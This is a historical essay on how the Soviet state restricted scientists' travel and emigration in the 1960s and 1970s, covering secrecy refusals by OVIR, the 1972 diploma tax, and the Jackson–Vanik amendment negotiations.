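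Such a ban was not complete. In 1965 the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovskii, Zhores Medvedev's superior at Obninsk, was due to receive a medal at a symposium in Brno, Czechoslovakia. The procedure for travel to socialist countries was less strict, but the regional Party organisation still blocked his dossier. Medvedev went to the same symposium as a tourist, with hardly any formalities.

### Secrets and permission to travel

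Access to secrets did not by itself determine which Soviet scientists could travel abroad. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear weapons programme, went to Britain with Khrushchev in April 1956 and lectured on fusion at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. Igor Tamm, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb until 1953, went to Stockholm in 1958 to receive his Nobel Prize. In the same period, the authorities did not let a biochemist go to Sheffield to talk about ageing.

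Political reliability and the state's need for prestige explain decisions about foreign travel much better than secrecy does. The government trusted Kurchatov and wanted to show him off. Officials had some reason to suspect Timofeev-Resovskii, who had refused to come home from Berlin in 1937, but they were worried about defection rather than secrets.

In the early 1960s the KGB renewed its efforts to limit the number of scientists who went abroad, and in 1963 it told its local branches to identify the leading scientists who needed protection from foreign intelligence. In 1970 it ordered officers to establish what secrets each traveller actually knew and to reduce the number of secret-holders who left the country. These repeated efforts strongly suggest that people with secrets were travelling abroad.

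### Defection and the cost to science

The state did have reason to fear defection. Gateway to Russia's *Was emigration from the USSR ever possible?* lists well-known defectors from the 1920s to the 1980s, including Stalin's secretary Boris Bazhanov, the intelligence officers Igor Gouzenko and Oleg Gordievsky, and the diplomat Arkady Shevchenko. None of them is a scientist. Most held posts in the government or the security services, so they must have been vetted at least as thoroughly as any physicist. Scientists may be missing from the list because the controls on them worked, and nobody can count the defections those controls prevented. But the state let 4,200 Academy staff travel abroad in 1970, so it was already accepting some risk, and it is hard to see what it gained by keeping Medvedev at home.

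Travel restrictions made it harder for Soviet biologists to catch up with the West. Genetics had fallen badly behind under Lysenko, and after Khrushchev's removal in 1964 biologists urgently needed to learn Western techniques. Reading foreign scientific journals was a poor substitute for visits. Most Soviet subscribers received photographic copies about six months late, after censors had cut out anything suspect, and the authorities opened all letters to and from abroad. Contacts with Eastern Europe, which Moscow had favoured in Stalin's last years, did not make up for this because research there was well below the Western level.

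In January 1977 the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, acknowledged in an order that unnecessary restrictions on the exchange of information were damaging the country's scientific and technical progress. The order concerned excessive classification in general, which affected foreign travel among other things.

Medvedev lost his job in 1969, after the authorities intercepted letters in which he was arranging to publish his brother's history of Stalinism abroad. That December he wrote to the Ministry of Health, asking for a two-year passport to travel abroad if there was an order against his doing scientific work. In May 1970 police and a psychiatrist took him to a mental hospital, which held him for nineteen days until protests by scientists and writers got him out. In July 1972 the world congress on ageing met in Kiev, where he needed no exit visa. *A Chronicle of Current Events* reported that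 the police detained him an hour before the opening and expelled him from the city. Soon afterwards the government finally let him go to Britain. He had been doing research there for eight months when, according to Time's *Soviet Union Exile for Dissenters*, the Soviet embassy in London summoned him, took away his passport and told him he was no longer a Soviet citizen.

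## Applying to emigrate in the 1970s and how secrecy was certified

Medvedev had gone to Britain on what was meant to be a temporary visit. Until about 1970 hardly anyone could leave the Soviet Union for good. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Aliya Figures* lists 224 Soviet immigrants to Israel in 1968, 3,011 in 1969 and about 32,000 in 1972.

### Why emigration opened

In 1966 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, said in Paris that his government was ready to let divided families reunite. Israel's victory in the Six-Day War of June 1967 encouraged many Soviet Jews to ask to leave, and in 1969 the government set a quota for departures, as Danyliv (2020) recounts in *The Jewish emigration from the USSR in the KGB documents*. Brezhnev relaxed the quotas in 1971. The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* attributes this to a desire to improve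 relations with the West.

William Korey of B'nai B'rith, an American Jewish organisation, also argued that Moscow had to take some account of Western opinion, because it wanted détente and American trade, partly out of fear of a conflict with China. His paper is now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder on Jewish emigration.

In *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union*, Salitan (1989) thinks Western observers exaggerated the role of foreign policy. Jewish emigration rose quickly in the late 1970s while relations with the United States worsened, and German emigration fell after 1976 while relations with West Germany improved. She puts more weight on domestic motives. Jews held many skilled jobs in the non-Russian republics, and their departure freed those jobs for local people.

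Détente seems the better explanation for the timing, but Salitan's account fits the early emigrants well, because few of them were people the state considered hard to replace. In March 1973 the Politburo discussed a KGB study of who was leaving. Between 1970 and 1972, 261 of every 1,000 Jews in Georgia had left, and 198 of every 1,000 in Lithuania. In Moscow only six in 1,000 had even applied. Of the 25,523 people who received visas in 1972, just 2,840 had a higher education, and 1,162 of those were engineers.

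Scientists had a growing reason to apply to emigrate. According to Korey, the authorities tightened the limits on Jewish university admissions from 1968, and the number of Jewish students fell from 111,900 in 1969 to 88,500 in 1972–73. A prominent Jewish scientist told an American colleague that he had applied for an exit visa because "there is no future here for my children".

### The invitation

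A hypothetical applicant to emigrate is an engineer of about forty at a Moscow institute that does some defence work. He has form 2 clearance, a wife, a fifteen-year-old son and an elderly mother.

An applicant first needed an invitation from a relative in Israel. Abraham Karlikow of the American Jewish Committee described the procedure in a report summarised by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. The relative obtained an affidavit, and the Finnish embassy in Tel Aviv certified it because Israel and the Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations.

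Many invitations disappeared in the post. The writer Efraim Sevela received his only on the third attempt. Some applicants had no relatives in Israel, so a stranger there posed as one. Danyliv writes that the authorities usually detected this and that the applicant then had no chance, but judging by the numbers, they seem to have let a good deal of it pass. Between 1968 and 1979 Israelis sent invitations to 598,100 people, of whom 228,700 received exit visas, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*. Most of the others were not refuseniks. Many never applied, and some renewed their invitations to keep the option open.

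An unwanted invitation could also do harm. Hrach Hovsepian had been chief engineer on the Nairi computers in Soviet Armenia and shared a state prize for them. He warned his mother and brother in the United States not to invite him, but they did. Paskevichyan explains in *OVIR* that someone in his position had to decline the invitation and publicly disown his relatives. Hovsepian applied to emigrate instead, and spent about ten years as a refusenik, working as a coal stoker, before he left in 1990.

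### The character reference and the meeting

The engineer could keep his plans fairly quiet until he needed a character reference, which the director, the party representative and the trade union representative at his institute all had to sign. Once he asked them for it, everyone there learned that he wanted to emigrate.

The institute would then usually hold a meeting about him. When V. Gauhman, who taught at the Moscow Civil Engineering Institute, applied in 1971, his colleagues condemned this as "an act incompatible with the high rank of a university teacher". Colleagues who refused to join in took a risk. Danyliv describes a meeting at Moscow State University, where 63 people considered expelling V. Godyak, a senior researcher in electronics, from the trade union. One person voted against and three abstained. Afterwards, officials held up a postgraduate's thesis, repeatedly summoned the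 woman who had voted against, and postponed her husband's doctoral defence.

The applicant often lost his job over the reference as well. Zborovsky notes that supervisors would write it only if he agreed to resign "voluntarily". If OVIR then refused him, he had neither a job nor a visa, and unemployment was a crime.

By early 1976 OVIR had replaced the reference with a simple certificate from the workplace. The same three people still had to sign it, and it had to show that the applicant owed the employer nothing, including books, tools and working clothes. Refuseniks complained that the certificate was sometimes harder to get than a reference, and that in practice they still had to leave their jobs first. The head of OVIR replied that people could bring the certificate after the decision, which the refuseniks had not heard before.

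### Parents' consent

The engineer also needed his mother's written consent, although he was forty. His wife had to sign too, and so did his son, because the rule covered children over 14. The committee that ran his building had to supply a document.

Officials defended the parental consent requirement as protection for old people who might need support. In a statement printed in A Chronicle of Current Events' *The Right to Leave, Nov 1979 (54.20-1)* (1979), applicants argued that signing a certificate neither creates nor cancels a duty to support one's parents, and that anyone who claims money has to prove the debt. The argument is legally sound, but it did not help applicants much with OVIR.

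Parents had their own reasons to refuse consent. They had lived through Stalin's rule, and having a relative abroad could damage the careers of the children who stayed. The state took advantage of this reluctance. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Refuseniks Pessimistic on New Emigration Law* reported that officials threatened the parents of some scientists with the loss of jobs or pensions to stop them from consenting. This was a convenient way to keep a scientist who knew no secrets, because the formal objection came from his parents.

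A persistent applicant could sometimes get around the rule. Leonid Varvak's mother-in-law refused to supply the required paper, so he tried to notify her through a notary that the family was leaving. The notary's office replied that the Justice Ministry had forbidden it to accept letters containing the words "Israel" and "OVIR", and would not put that refusal in writing. Varvak complained to a judge in person. According to A Chronicle of Current Events, OVIR accepted his application a week later without the paper.

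### OVIR and the 1970 Statute

After gathering all this, the engineer went back to OVIR, filled in the forms and paid a fee of about $45. Even handing in the papers could take weeks. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jacobson Soviet Red Tape Stems Tide of Growing Jewish Emigration* describes an office in Odessa that opened three days a week, took 60 applications a day and had a backlog of 1,000. At that rate, a new applicant waited five to six weeks.

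The legal basis for emigration procedures was the Statute on Entry into the USSR and Exit from the USSR. The Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, approved its 19 points on 22 September 1970. The government did not publish grounds for refusal until it announced a further decree in November 1986.

The statute was not secret. The American Society of International Law's translation, *Statute on Entry Into the USSR and Exit From the USSR* (1987), cites the official collection of government decrees for 1970. An archive record at OSA in Budapest, *Regulations on Entry into the USSR and Departure from the USSR* (1970), shows that copies also circulated in samizdat, presumably because the official text was hard to find.

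Officials were also vague about the emigration law. On 16 February 1976 six refuseniks, among them the physicist Mark Azbel and the activist Anatoly Shcharansky, met at the Central Committee with Albert Ivanov, the head of its administrative department, and Vladimir Obidin, the head of OVIR. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Negotiations in Central Committee, May 1976 (40.12)* (1976) has a shortened transcript, which probably came from the refuseniks. Obidin told them that a law on emigration had appeared in the gazette of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. When they asked for the reference, he said he could not remember it exactly, but that the law was much the same as the notice on the wall in OVIR offices.

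### How employers certified secrecy

After the engineer submitted his papers, officials had to establish whether he knew any secrets. At the 1976 meeting, the refuseniks asked how officials did this. Ivanov answered that "the enterprise concerned itself decides in each case" how many years must pass before a specialist no longer counts as a holder of secrets. He added that there were no written instructions on the length of the waiting period and never would be.

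Ivanov did not explain how the question reached the enterprise or who answered it there. The First Department kept the clearance records, so it must have had a large part in the answer. The check must also have gone beyond the applicant's current job, because OVIR refused people over military service or defence work that had ended many years earlier. If an engineer had worked at three institutes, an objection from any one of them would have been enough for a refusal.

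The certificate seems to have depended more on the workplace than on the person. Danyliv found that "regime" refusals in the KGB's files covered anyone who had worked at a plant that used classified technology or made classified goods, or who had learned military secrets while serving in a military unit. Leonid Stonov believed he got his first refusal because he had worked on pesticides in a chemical laboratory. A cautious director could decide based on whether the plant had any secrets, without checking whether the applicant had read a particular report.

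The refusenik Vladimir Slepak asked why the state did not at least announce a maximum waiting period. Ivanov replied that "matters which were not secret yesterday could become secret tomorrow, and vice versa." He said a man with a high clearance might leave at once, while OVIR might refuse someone with the lowest clearance because his field had since become secret.

This has some merit, because obscure research can acquire a military use. But a person who left the field before that happened knows only the earlier, open work. Ivanov's rule would keep him in the country because of discoveries his former colleagues made later.

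If the waiting period ran from a person's last access to secrets, an engineer who hoped to emigrate had reason to leave secret work early, take an unclassified and probably worse job, and apply a few years later. Presumably many did. But planning was very difficult, because they had to guess how long to wait, and according to Ivanov the period could change after they had resigned.

Military service caused a similar problem for the young. Universities expelled students who applied to emigrate, which made them liable for conscription, and OVIR could then refuse them because of what they had learned in the army. Gleb Kuperman of Chernovtsy told the army before his call-up that he wanted to emigrate, and the army noted this in his papers. Two years after he was discharged, OVIR refused him because of his service. When the refuseniks raised the case, Ivanov said that service alone was not a reason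 to refuse someone and that OVIR should word its replies more accurately.

### The spoken answer

OVIR, the visa office, normally took up to six months to decide, but it had no legal deadline and some people waited for years. It then called the applicant in to tell him the decision. If he was approved, he usually had five to ten days to pack and leave, and he lost his citizenship. He also had to pay for the visa and, for a short time from 1972, repay the state for his education.

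When an application was refused on secrecy grounds, the official gave the reason as "regime considerations". He told other refused applicants that their departure was "inexpedient" (*netselesoobrazno*), a term that could cover any reason. When 170 refuseniks asked for the reasons in writing, an inspector told them to stop complaining and added, "We will keep you as long as we need."

Sometimes the reason for a refusal had nothing to do with the applicant. V. Bokov, who ran the Leningrad OVIR, justified one refusal by saying that the United States had not ratified the SALT-2 arms treaty. In another case, Obidin refused to let a couple join their daughter in Israel. Since they had two more daughters at home, he said, it would be more logical for the one in Israel to come back.

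The lack of a written answer mattered most in secrecy cases. An applicant who knew which job or document had caused the refusal could have argued that the work had already been published or was obsolete. The engineer did not know which of his former employers had objected, so he had nothing to contest.

### Employer, ministry and KGB

Three institutions could keep the engineer in the country. His employer could certify that he knew secrets or withhold the papers. The Interior Ministry, through OVIR, could reject the application. The KGB could object for "operational reasons". According to Danyliv, it did this with the most active Jews.

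Refusal was the safe choice for an employer. A director who certified that a man's knowledge was out of date could be blamed if it proved useful abroad, and gained nothing if it did not. He faced no penalty for saying the man should wait another five years. He might also want to keep the worker. In December 1977 a collective farm in the Voronezh region refused to let four families leave, saying there would be nobody left to do the work. Many institutes, however, dismissed the specialists whose departure they were blocking.

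OVIR officials also had reason to refuse. Nobody could show that a refusal was wrong, but if they let out someone who knew secrets, the mistake could be traced to them.

The KGB sometimes wanted people to emigrate. It tried to get rid of the leaders of Zionist groups quickly, and the 1973 study suggests that the authorities actively pushed out religious and "nationalistic" Jews, people with criminal records and pensioners. An activist without a secret clearance could therefore have a better chance of leaving than a politically inactive engineer who had one.

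None of these bodies had its own reason to let the engineer go. When large numbers of people left, they could do so because the leadership in Moscow wanted them to. Salitan infers from the parallel trends in Jewish and German departures that the leadership made these decisions centrally. She also found that local officials had considerable freedom in applying them, so an applicant's chances depended partly on where he lived.

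At the 1976 meeting Ivanov, a senior party official, spoke openly about the state's wish to keep skilled people. Vitaly Rubin, a specialist in ancient Chinese philosophy who could hardly have known a military secret, said OVIR had refused him as "a valuable specialist". Ivanov did not deny it. He asked whether the country, if it had two such specialists, could let both of them leave, and then asked the same about a clinic where 70 per cent of the doctors were Jewish. The objection to Rubin's leaving was not firm, since Shindler's *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate* reports that the authorities gave him permission later that year.

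### Applying again

Karlikow wrote that a refused applicant could appeal within three months and, if that failed, had to wait a year before applying again. The six-month rule, which allowed no appeal, probably came later. The engineer could not just renew his old application but had to collect almost every paper again, including a certificate from an employer who might already have dismissed him. This took one or two months of steady work.

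Refused applicants usually had to wait six months before reapplying, but OVIR told some to come back in five years and a few not to come back at all. In Kharkov, when emigration was falling, officials reportedly made applicants sign a declaration that if OVIR refused them, they could not apply again and would find a job within a month. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency carried this report from two American campaign groups, which feared that other cities would copy the rule.

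### How many left and how many were held for secrecy

The figures below combine several counts. The 1970 to 1975 figures come from US government papers in the Reagan Library, and the 1976 figure is from Van den Berg and Simons. The 1977 and 1978 totals are from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Some 29000 Jews Left USSR in 1978 the Highest in Five Years*, and the rest are from Salitan.

| Year | Jewish emigrants |
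|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 |
| 1971 | 14,300 |
| 1972 | 31,300 |
| 1973 | 34,800 |
| 1974 | 20,200 |
| 1975 | 13,200 |
| 1976 | 14,200 |
| 1977 | 16,737 |
| 1978 | 28,858 |
| 1979 | 51,320 |
| 1980 | 21,471 |
| 1981 | 9,447 |
| 1982 | 2,688 |
| 1983 | 1,314 |
| 1984 | 896 |
| 1985 | 1,140 |
| 1986 | 914 |

The total is about 264,000. Other sources differ slightly, mainly because some count visas and others count arrivals in Vienna or Israel, and some leave out children. The largest gap is for 1972, when the KGB counted 25,523 visas and the American count was 31,300 emigrants. These differences don't change the general pattern of peaks in 1973 and 1979 followed by a collapse.

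Ivanov claimed in 1976 that 98.4 per cent of the people who wanted to emigrate had gone. He must have counted only people whose applications OVIR had accepted for processing, which leaves out everyone who could not get an invitation, a reference or a parent's signature. With about 120,000 departures by then, his percentage still implied that roughly 2,000 people had been refused. The KGB's figures for 1972 suggest a somewhat lower approval rate, with 25,523 visas for about 27,000 applications, though some of the other applicants may still have been waiting for an answer.

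Danyliv's statement that the overwhelming majority of applicants were refused can't be right for the 1970s as a whole, though it may be closer to the truth for the years after 1981. The roughly 11,000 refuseniks still waiting in 1987 equalled about 4 per cent of the number of people who had left since 1970, but twelve times the number who left in 1986.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of these refusals cited secrecy. Ivanov listed it first among the usual reasons, and by late 1986 the Los Angeles Times was calling it the most common. Danyliv found thousands of such refusals in the KGB's files, but a person who applied every six months could have received a dozen of them. One secrecy refusal could also keep a whole family from leaving, as happened to the Brailovskys.

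OVIR's claims of secrecy were unreliable. On 31 July 1978 an OVIR colonel told a dissident named Nekipelov that he could not leave "on security grounds". Nekipelov had never had access to state secrets, and OVIR had earlier given him other reasons, including ones about his twin brother and his son's army service. In his written protest to the ministry, which appears in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978*, he said that the real security grounds were his opinions.

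## The diploma tax of 1972 and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

In the autumn of 1972, an applicant approved by OVIR could still be unable to leave because of a new charge on educated emigrants. On 3 August the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet decreed that citizens moving permanently to a non-socialist country must repay the cost of their higher education, postgraduate study and academic degrees. The same day the Council of Ministers told the ministries to set the fees and allowed officials to reduce or waive them "in exceptional cases". The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Full Texts of Visa Fee Laws* contains both texts. On paper the charge, which became known in the West as the diploma tax, applied to any emigrant with a degree, Jewish or not.

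Officials posted price lists in OVIR offices in August 1972, but the government did not publish the decree and the scale of fees until around the turn of the year. Observers quoted in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Union Has No Intention of Rescinding Head Tax* reasoned that Moscow must now intend to keep the tax, since it could have dropped an unpublished decree without embarrassment. However, the government stopped collecting the tax within three months.

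### The price of a degree

The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviets Impose Stiff Costs* reports the scale of charges that Jewish sources in Moscow gave by telephone. The last column of the table below compares each charge with a monthly salary of 150 roubles, the top of the range that Time's *Ransom for Soviet Jews?* gives for an average university graduate.

| Education | Charge in roubles | Years of pay at 150 roubles a month |
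|---|---|---|
| Humanities institute | 4,500 | 2.5 |
| Polytechnic | 7,700 | 4.3 |
| College of arts or music | 9,600 | 5.3 |
| University | 12,200 | 6.8 |
| University and scientific institute | 17,600 | 9.8 |
| Professor | 19,400 | 10.8 |

Other reports differ a little. *Time* gives a range of 4,800 to 21,000 roubles. Shindler, in *The Price of a Jew*, puts the maximum at 52,000 roubles for an eminent professor, but he converts this to £16,000, which would be 32,000 roubles at the exchange rate he uses for a teacher's tax. One of his two figures is probably a misprint.

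A candidate of science held a degree roughly equal to a Western PhD. According to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter by a former refusenik, a candidate paid 1,700 roubles for each of three years of graduate study on top of the charge for the first degree. A candidate with a university degree therefore owed 12,200 + 5,100 = 17,300 roubles. Every adult emigrant also paid 900 roubles for the exit visa and for giving up Soviet citizenship, bringing the candidate's total to 18,200. That was just over ten years' pay at 150 roubles a month. An established researcher presumably earned more, but even at 250 roubles a month the total was six years' pay.

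Some people paid less than the full tax. Boris Shumilin, a deputy interior minister, said that officials waived it for older emigrants and reduced it for others according to how long they had worked. He claimed that it affected only about 10 per cent of applicants. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Clarification of Head Tax Welcomed but Still Unacceptable* reported his statement and the reply of Richard Maass, who chaired the main American Jewish body on the issue and still wanted the tax abolished.

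### The case for repayment

A Soviet official told Time, "We are not in the business of training engineers for Israel." Officials argued that because higher education was free, graduates who emigrated owed the state what it had cost. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *New Exit Fees Represent Debt for Schooling* reports that when five Jewish families told the Finance Ministry they could not pay, officials replied that they should be grateful the state was not also charging them for nurseries, schools, flats and medical care.

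The journal *Za Rubezhom* claimed that UNESCO had sanctioned such a tax. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *USSR Distorted UNESCO Resolution to Justify Head Tax Policy*, the journal was relying on a 1970 conference report that deplored the migration of talent, especially from developing countries. Deploring that migration did not amount to authorising a tax on emigrants.

The official argument has some merit, because a state that pays for a long training loses when the graduate leaves. But no Soviet law had required these people to repay anything when they enrolled, and graduates already worked for three years wherever the government sent them. Emigrants also forfeited their property and pensions, and Vladimir Mash, an economist at Moscow State University, calculated that these losses were worth more than the tax. Shumilin's reductions for years worked also implied that graduates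 could work off the debt by staying in their jobs, and on that reasoning most people in mid-career owed little.

The tax was based on education, regardless of access to secrets, so a typist with top-secret clearance and no degree owed nothing, while a musician who had never been near a defence plant owed 9,600 roubles. Of the three motives for keeping specialists in the country, only the wish to retain skilled people, or at least to be compensated for losing them, explains such a scale.

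The diploma tax and the secrecy rules together made it hard for young Jews to emigrate whether or not they studied. Those who studied owed a tax they could not pay, while those who did not faced conscription and then a possible secrecy refusal over their army service.

### Protests

The tax came two months after Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow, and American Jewish organisations thought the Soviet leaders had deceived him by waiting until he had gone home to impose it. Benjamin Levich, an electrochemist and corresponding member of the Academy of Sciences, headed a group of ten refusenik scientists who wrote that the tax would turn educated Jews into the slaves of the twentieth century. Shindler puts the tax on Levich's family of six at £41,100, while the Wende Museum's chapter puts it at over 100,000 roubles, or about seventy years of an engineer's salary.

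On 19 September activists took a petition to the reception room of the Supreme Soviet, and police detained 31 of them. The same day Vladimir Slepak, who would later question Ivanov about waiting periods, joined an attempted hunger strike at the Central Telegraph in Moscow and was jailed for fifteen days. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *12 Professors Urge USSR to End Policy of Excessive Visa Fees* (1972) reported that the presidents of twelve Pennsylvania colleges and universities wrote to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and to the head of the Academy.

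Refuseniks and their American supporters also wanted to penalise Moscow economically for the policy. A trade agreement of October 1972 was to give the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation status, meaning the ordinary tariffs that the United States charged most of its trading partners. Only Congress could grant this status, so it could also withhold it.

Several people have claimed or been given credit for the idea of linking trade to emigration. Slepak credited Kirill Khenkin, a former Soviet spy turned dissident. Jerry Goodman, who ran the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, traced it to a congressman's aide whose name he had forgotten, and to a group of Senate and House staff who met with Jewish lobbyists. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington presented his plan to Goodman's organisation on 26 September 1972. The next day, its leaders approved the plan and Jackson announced it in the Senate.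 Charles Vanik, an Ohio congressman, sponsored it in the House, where it had 238 supporters, more than half the members, by early February 1973. Jackson formally introduced it on 16 March on behalf of 77 of the 100 senators.

### The Politburo on 20 March 1973

The Politburo discussed the amendment four days later, and a shorthand record of the meeting survives. Brezhnev was planning a visit to Washington in June and complained that the tax was getting in the way. He had already told the KGB to let some people out without paying. Andropov, the KGB chairman, said it had done so twice, for 600 people each time, but had treated the order as temporary and resumed charging. He apologised for carrying out Brezhnev's latest instruction several days late and said that collection had stopped on Monday, the day before the meeting.

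Brezhnev read out the receipts from the tax and asked why the country needed the money. In 1972, 912 graduates had paid 4,427,000 roubles, and in the first two months of 1973, 393 had paid 1,561,375. Payments averaged about 4,850 roubles per person in 1972 and 3,970 in 1973, near the bottom of the official scale. Either the reductions were generous or few university graduates were leaving, and probably both.

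He did not want people with valuable skills to leave. Andropov warned that doctors and engineers were going and that even academicians were now applying. The premier, Kosygin, said, "we should not be letting out those whom we don't want to let go". Brezhnev agreed that this applied to mid-level specialists as well as academicians. Nobody in the translated extracts mentions secrets, although these men were discussing the same people whom OVIR was refusing on secrecy grounds. Their discussion is better evidence of motive than anything OVIR told applicants, because they were talking among themselves and did not expect anyone to publish the record.

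Brezhnev also did not want written instructions. He proposed calling in the officials and instructing them in person, because some people would not understand and might blurt out that these were "tactical steps".

On 22 March Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist whom the government used to release such news, wrote in an Israeli newspaper that OVIR would stop collecting the tax but that the law would remain, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Victor Louis Says USSR Will No Longer Implement Head Tax* (1973). Official messages to Washington on 30 March and 10 April explained that the decree allowed exemptions and that the authorities were now granting them with no time limit, so Moscow saw no need to repeal it. On 19 April Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger read the messages to Jewish leaders, and both men called the arrangement face-saving. The State Department's *Editorial Note*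 prints part of the taped conversation.

### What the amendment denied

Jackson did not withdraw the amendment. He wanted a legal guarantee because Moscow could revive the tax at any time and the tax was only one of many obstacles to leaving.

The bill text in the Senate Finance Committee's *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974) applied to countries with a "nonmarket economy", in practice communist ones, unless they already had ordinary tariffs when the law took effect. If such a country failed the emigration test, its goods did not qualify for most-favoured-nation tariffs, it could not use American government credits or guarantees, and the president could not conclude a commercial agreement with it.

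A country failed the amendment's test if the president found that it denied its citizens "the right or opportunity to emigrate", charged more than a nominal tax on emigration or exit papers, or made anyone pay more than a nominal sum for wanting to leave. The two conditions about money would have covered the diploma tax, which nobody was collecting by then. The first condition would also have covered the secrecy refusals, since it made no exception for people who knew state secrets.

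A country that met the test could trade on normal terms as long as the president reported to Congress on its emigration practice every June and December. If a country did not meet the test, the president could still lift the penalties by executive order under a waiver that Jackson added late in 1974. He had to tell Congress that doing so would substantially promote free emigration, and that he had received assurances that the country's practice would from then on lead substantially towards it. The waiver was easier to meet than the test because a country could qualify by promising to improve.

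The waiver power lasted 18 months at first. To extend it by 12 months, the president had to ask Congress at least 30 days before it expired and give his reasons for each country. Congress was supposed to approve the first renewal by vote, but the power could continue without one if neither house objected. Later renewals, which a country needed each year to keep its lower tariffs, took effect automatically unless the House or the Senate passed a resolution against them within 60 days.

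Brezhnev hated this arrangement. He told Kissinger in Moscow in October 1974 that the two governments had agreed on trade status two and a half years earlier, in return for Soviet repayment of wartime debts. He complained that China was getting the status outright, while the Soviet Union was to have it "only as a special favor and only for 18 months". He hit the table and said Moscow could not accept such a gift.

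### The letters of October 1974

The waiver was part of a compromise that Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had spent months negotiating with Jackson. In August Jackson asked for clearer assurances that the Soviet authorities would not use a security clearance to hold someone "for a prolonged period or indefinitely", as Kissinger told President Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Kissinger thought Jackson's demands overall went beyond what Moscow would tolerate, but on this point he redrafted his own letter to promise more definitely that people with clearances would be told when they could leave.

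On 18 October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters, which the Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson released as *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974). Kissinger wrote that the Soviet side had assured the administration that it would not punish applicants, for instance by dismissing them from their jobs, or obstruct their applications. The diploma tax would stay suspended. Soviet law limited the emigration of people with "certain security clearances", but they would be "informed of the date on which they may expect to become eligible".

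Jackson's reply was more specific. He understood that applicants would no longer need their parents' permission and that officials would not conscript or prosecute people for applying. He took 60,000 visas a year as the minimum standard for initial compliance. He accepted special rules for people who had seen "genuinely sensitive classified information", but expected them to become eligible "within three years of the date on which they last were exposed".

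The three-year limit therefore appears in Jackson's letter alone. Kissinger promised only that the president would treat Jackson's understandings as "among the considerations" in deciding on a waiver, and no Soviet official signed anything. If Moscow had accepted the limit, everyone who had left secret work before October 1971 could have emigrated immediately. Even Kissinger's weaker version would have helped, because applicants given a date could have planned around it.

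Six days later Kissinger met Brezhnev in the Kremlin. The White House record, *Kissinger/Brezhnev Talks in Moscow* (1974), shows Brezhnev angrily holding up a paper from the interior minister. According to the paper, about 14,000 people wanted to leave and another 1,815 applications were pending. Brezhnev asked where he was supposed to find 60,000. Kissinger answered that 60,000 was Jackson's figure, not the administration's, and that Moscow had promised only to put no obstacles in the way of applicants. "Except on grounds of national security," said Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. "Exactly correct," Kissinger replied, and he repeated the exception twice more without mentioning a time limit.

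Earlier in the meeting Kissinger had shown that he understood how flexible national security was as a reason to refuse emigration. He joked that he would gladly arrange for Jackson to emigrate to the Soviet Union, where "you can keep him on national security grounds without problem".

In February 1976, Ivanov still would not tell refuseniks in Moscow even the maximum time they would have to wait, whatever Gromyko had said to Kissinger about dates.

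### Moscow turns the agreement down

On 26 October Gromyko handed Kissinger a letter denying that the Soviet government had given any assurances about easing emigration. He wrote that Kissinger's exchange with Jackson had created a "distorted impression", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. The public did not see the letter for almost eight weeks. On 3 December Kissinger urged the Senate Finance Committee to leave what he called "a satisfactory compromise" alone, according to the agency's *Kissinger Appeals to Congress to Keep JM-V Legislation Intact*.

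TASS, the Soviet news agency, published Gromyko's letter on 18 December, while Kissinger was having breakfast with Dobrynin. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1974) describes an assistant running in with the text and Kissinger losing his temper. Dobrynin answered that Congress was making things worse than they had been in 1972. A separate bill would cap American credits to the Soviet Union at 300 million dollars over four years, which he called next to nothing between two such large countries. Kissinger said his assistants had not warned him about it and telephoned Ford to suggest threatening a veto.

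Congress passed both measures, and Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975. On 14 January the American government announced that Moscow "cannot accept a trading relationship" on the terms of the new law. *Exchange of Letters Concerning Emigration from the U.S.S.R* (1975) reproduces the statement. The 1972 trade agreement did not come into force.

Supporters of Jackson's amendment have blamed the credit limit, which Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed. The Wende Museum's chapter argues that the amendment offered Moscow a reward for good behaviour and that Stevenson made the reward too small to matter. Dobrynin's complaints partly support this. But Brezhnev had rejected the 18-month waiver in October, before Dobrynin and Kissinger discussed the credit limit, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet leaders objected to both the credit limit and the supervision, and the surviving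 records do not show which mattered more.

### The dispute over its effect

Andrei Sakharov, the main designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the amendment's best-known Soviet supporter. In September 1973 he asked Congress to pass it in an open letter. He denied that it interfered in Soviet internal affairs, since the right to leave was a matter of international law. He also pointed out that many people besides Jews wanted to leave, and argued that abandoning the amendment would betray them. The Stalin Digital Archive's *The KGB File of Andrei Sakharov* includes a KGB report to the party's Central Committee on his views about emigration and the amendment.

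Refuseniks took risks to support the amendment. In March 1973, a group of 309 from six cities signed a letter to Congress backing it. When Vanik himself began to waver and came to Moscow to talk them out of supporting it, they refused.

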